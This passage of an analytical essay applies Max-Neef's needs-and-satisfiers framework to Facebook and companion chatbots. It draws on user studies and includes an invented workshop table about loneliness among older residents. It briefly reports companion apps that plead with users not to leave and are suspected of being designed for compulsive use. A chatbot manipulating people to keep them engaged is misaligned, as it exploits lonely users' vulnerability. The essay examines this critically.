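| Inhibiting satisfier | leisure, at the expense of understanding, creation, freedom and identity |
| Singular satisfier | leisure, subsistence, participation |
| Synergic satisfier | no strong examples |

Participation and leisure each appear twice in the table. Quintana and Valbuena explain that only some of the students made each judgment, so the table shows disagreement as well as agreement. A student who used Facebook to organize something and another who only looked at photographs could judge participation differently and both be right.

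The students thought that family, partners and close friends were more likely to be synergic, and some objected to Facebook calling every contact a "friend". Several doubted that profiles represented people's identities. Some had more than one account, used a false name or showed only an eye or a mouth in their profile picture. These reports support the entry for identity quite well because the students were describing their own behavior. Their entry for affection is more of an opinion, since nobody measured whether they had become closer to anyone.

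Most of the students said that losing their account would not affect them, and two had suspended theirs at some point. If they were right, demand for Facebook was not persistent enough for it to be a pseudo-satisfier. But people may underestimate how much they would miss something. American users in the 2018 deactivation trial wanted a substantial payment to leave for a month, although they lived in a different country and were responding to an actual offer.

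The students also believed that Facebook could be synergic if people used it more thoughtfully, so Quintana and Valbuena recommend education. They don't discuss how Facebook chose which posts to show. That may have seemed reasonable in 2011, but advice to use a feed thoughtfully is of limited help if the company has trained it on what people can't resist.

Both studies found that life online provides leisure, but their findings on affection and identity differ. The Mexican study covered digital environments in general and took place more than a decade later, which may explain some of the difference. A private message to a friend, for example, is better suited to affection than a public profile. Neither study included companion chatbots as people use them today.

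### What chatbot users say they get

The main interview and forum studies of chatbot users do not use Max-Neef's categories, so the classifications below are inferences.

Eom and Renner (2026), in *Interpersonalized Affordances*, interviewed 20 people who had used AI companions for between four months and five years. They used the "uses and gratifications" approach from media research, which starts with what audiences want from a medium and postpones judgment about whether it is good for them, so the interviews are a good source on the satisfaction users feel. The participants valued being able to talk at any hour, say anything without judgment and feel heard. One described waking at night unable to tell an asthma attack from an anxiety attack, when it was too late to call a friend or a therapist. Another, who is autistic, worried about oversharing with people and felt safer telling some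 things to an AI.

Several users came to need the chatbot less. One used a therapeutic chat every day for six months to analyze social interactions, then deleted it and said, "I realized I can do it on my own." Another saw the chatbot as a way to cope with a stressful period and planned to stop afterward. A pseudo-satisfier would probably have kept them coming back, so these accounts are some evidence that the chatbot did what its users wanted. But stressful periods also end on their own, and people who quit satisfied may remember the product as more helpful than it was.

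Other users went the opposite way. One started by asking for a cookie recipe and came to rely on several chatbots as "extensions of their emotional workload". Eom and Renner recruited all their participants from Reddit forums about AI companions, where enthusiasts are probably overrepresented, and they say such accounts can't establish whether companions improve well-being or displace people.

*Social Snacks* (Ye, 2026) draws on interviews about chatbots and mental health by the research institute Data & Society. One participant, Trevor, joked about the $20 a month he paid for ChatGPT, which he used as an AI girlfriend: "Twenty bucks for a diet girlfriend is pretty good, right?" Another participant, Ariel, suspected that companies could design ChatGPT to make people want more of it, as they do with junk food.

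Ye concludes that AI companions give people a taste of connection but not the "social nutrition" that would sustain them. The interviews can't show this, because people can't tell from the feeling of connection whether it is sustaining them. Trevor's joke counts slightly against calling his AI girlfriend a pseudo-satisfier, because he knows that she is a substitute and told the interviewers that you can never really replace humans. If he thinks he is getting a little comfort and he is, the sensation isn't false. It would be false if he thought the relationship was making him less lonely from month to month and it wasn't.

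A more useful part of Ye's essay matches each advantage users mention with something missing from the relationship. Users who can't burden a chatbot also can't help it, and a companion that is always available never requires them to fit in with anyone else's plans. Helping corresponds to the generosity and care for others in the affection row of the matrix. Users seem to be reporting accurately what they like while also describing what is absent.

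In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026) analyzed 5,370 posts, along with comments, from eleven Reddit forums. Some forums were about AI companions and others about mental health or religion, so the number of posts is weak evidence of how common any experience is. The researchers also paraphrased what people wrote to protect their privacy, so we can't conclude much from the exact wording.

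One user said that Character.AI was their only daily social contact. Another worked odd hours, came home to nobody and had begun to look forward to the evening's chat. A third advised fellow users to step back and ask whether chatbots had helped them in the long run, which is in effect a question about lasting satisfaction. Huang and colleagues found that communities both defended and challenged members' reliance on AI. A forum can therefore work a little like one of Max-Neef's workshops, but it has no facilitator and tends not to include people who have lost interest in chatbots.

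### When the alternative is isolation

Many defenses of companion chatbots start from the claim that their users have nobody else. Ye, who is otherwise critical, writes that for many users the alternative "is not a thriving social life but isolation". If this is true, it's unfair to compare a chatbot with a good friend.

Some users are clearly socially isolated, but Eom and Renner found that not all of their participants were. One, who was recently divorced, dealt with more than a hundred people a day at work but missed deeper conversation. Another chatted with an AI on the couch in the evening while their husband was upstairs programming. Bethanie Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika and found that these students were lonelier than typical students but still felt they had a lot of social support.

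"No alternative" can therefore mean that a person knows nobody, that everyone they know is asleep, or that they are afraid to talk to the people they know. Trevor described the last of these when he said "we're isolated because we're scared of being judged". A chatbot might reduce that fear by giving people practice, or make it easier to avoid the people they are afraid of. One person Eom and Renner interviewed became more confident and "more hungry" for social contact after opening up to an AI. The survey of Chinese vocational students, however, linked support from chatbots to more anxiety about dealing with people.

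Even when the claim is true, it proves less than it seems to. Suppose the widower scores 8 out of 10 for loneliness when he spends his evenings alone, and would score 4 if the council reopened a lunch club it closed last year. If he scores 7 with the chatbot, that is one point better than his only current alternative. The chatbot is then a weak singular satisfier of affection, and much worse than the lunch club would be.

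If the widower feels comforted every night but still scores 8, the lack of an alternative doesn't make the chatbot a real satisfier. A hungry man who fills his stomach with water hasn't eaten, even if there is no food in the house. But the false sensation matters less when the hour he spends with the chatbot displaces nothing, because that hour is unlikely to make his need harder to meet. Taking the chatbot away would leave him just as lonely and without its comfort.

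The argument is strongest for people in danger. Thirty students in the Replika survey (3%) credited the app with stopping their suicidal thoughts. If they are right, the app served their need for protection, whether or not it also served their need for affection. That the app is a poor substitute for a friend is a poor reason to dismiss their accounts.

People's alternatives to a chatbot also change. Someone who starts using one because nobody is around may still be using it when a new colleague suggests a drink. Interviewers could track these changes by asking people whom they could call at nine in the evening, both before they start using a chatbot and six months later. If the list gets shorter among users but not among similar non-users, isolation has become partly a result of using the chatbot, not just a reason for it.

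Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, object to treating isolation as a given. They argue that governments have cut mental health services and community facilities, and that companies now sell companions to fill the gap. This leaves each customer to manage loneliness privately, though it is partly a collective problem. Their title adapts the cultural theorist Lauren Berlant's "cruel optimism", an attachment to a hope that gets in the way of the life it promises. By their account, companion apps promise intimacy but can't return it, and they make users more dependent. This closely matches the worse kind of pseudo-satisfier.

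Muldoon and Parke offer a theory rather than new evidence about users, and their statement that these systems are incapable of meeting genuine emotional needs assumes what the trials were meant to test. Their argument also covers only dedicated companion apps, not Trevor's ChatGPT. But their political point holds even if chatbots do some good. The relevant comparison is with a score of 8 when the widower decides how to spend tonight, but with a score of 4 when the council decides whether to reopen the lunch club. The council can't justify keeping the club closed because he has a chatbot.

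### An affection row with a chatbot in it

The following table is an invented example of what residents of a housing block for older people might write for affection in a workshop. The group includes the widower and a few others who talk to chatbots.

| | Being | Having | Doing | Interacting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What gets in the way | reserve, fear of being a burden | no lunch club, an app that pleads with people to stay | skipping cards to talk to the chatbot, telling it about grief and telling nobody else | long evenings, a locked common room |
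| What the group wants | openness, patience | friends in the building, a shared garden | cooking for someone, visiting neighbors who are ill | an open common room, time together after supper |
| What could lead there | willingness to ask for help | a rota for the key, a chatbot that says goodbye politely | calling one person before opening the app, asking the chatbot to help word an invitation | a Thursday supper, with chatbots left for later in the evening |

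The chatbot appears in both the first and last rows because the residents are judging how they use it. They can start the key rota and the Thursday supper themselves, and both could be synergic, since running them would also involve participation and leisure. Only the company can change the app's goodbye messages, so the residents might write to the company or choose another app.

The widower may object that his hour with the chatbot doesn't interfere with anyone. The group could provisionally record it as a singular satisfier and ask a researcher to report anonymous loneliness scores in six months.

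In this example, nobody put the chatbot in the row for what the group wants. Young Canadians in workshops on AI similarly rejected AI as a primary source of connection, though this doesn't rule it out as a secondary one. People who can't leave their homes might fill in that row differently, and a facilitator would have to visit them to find out.
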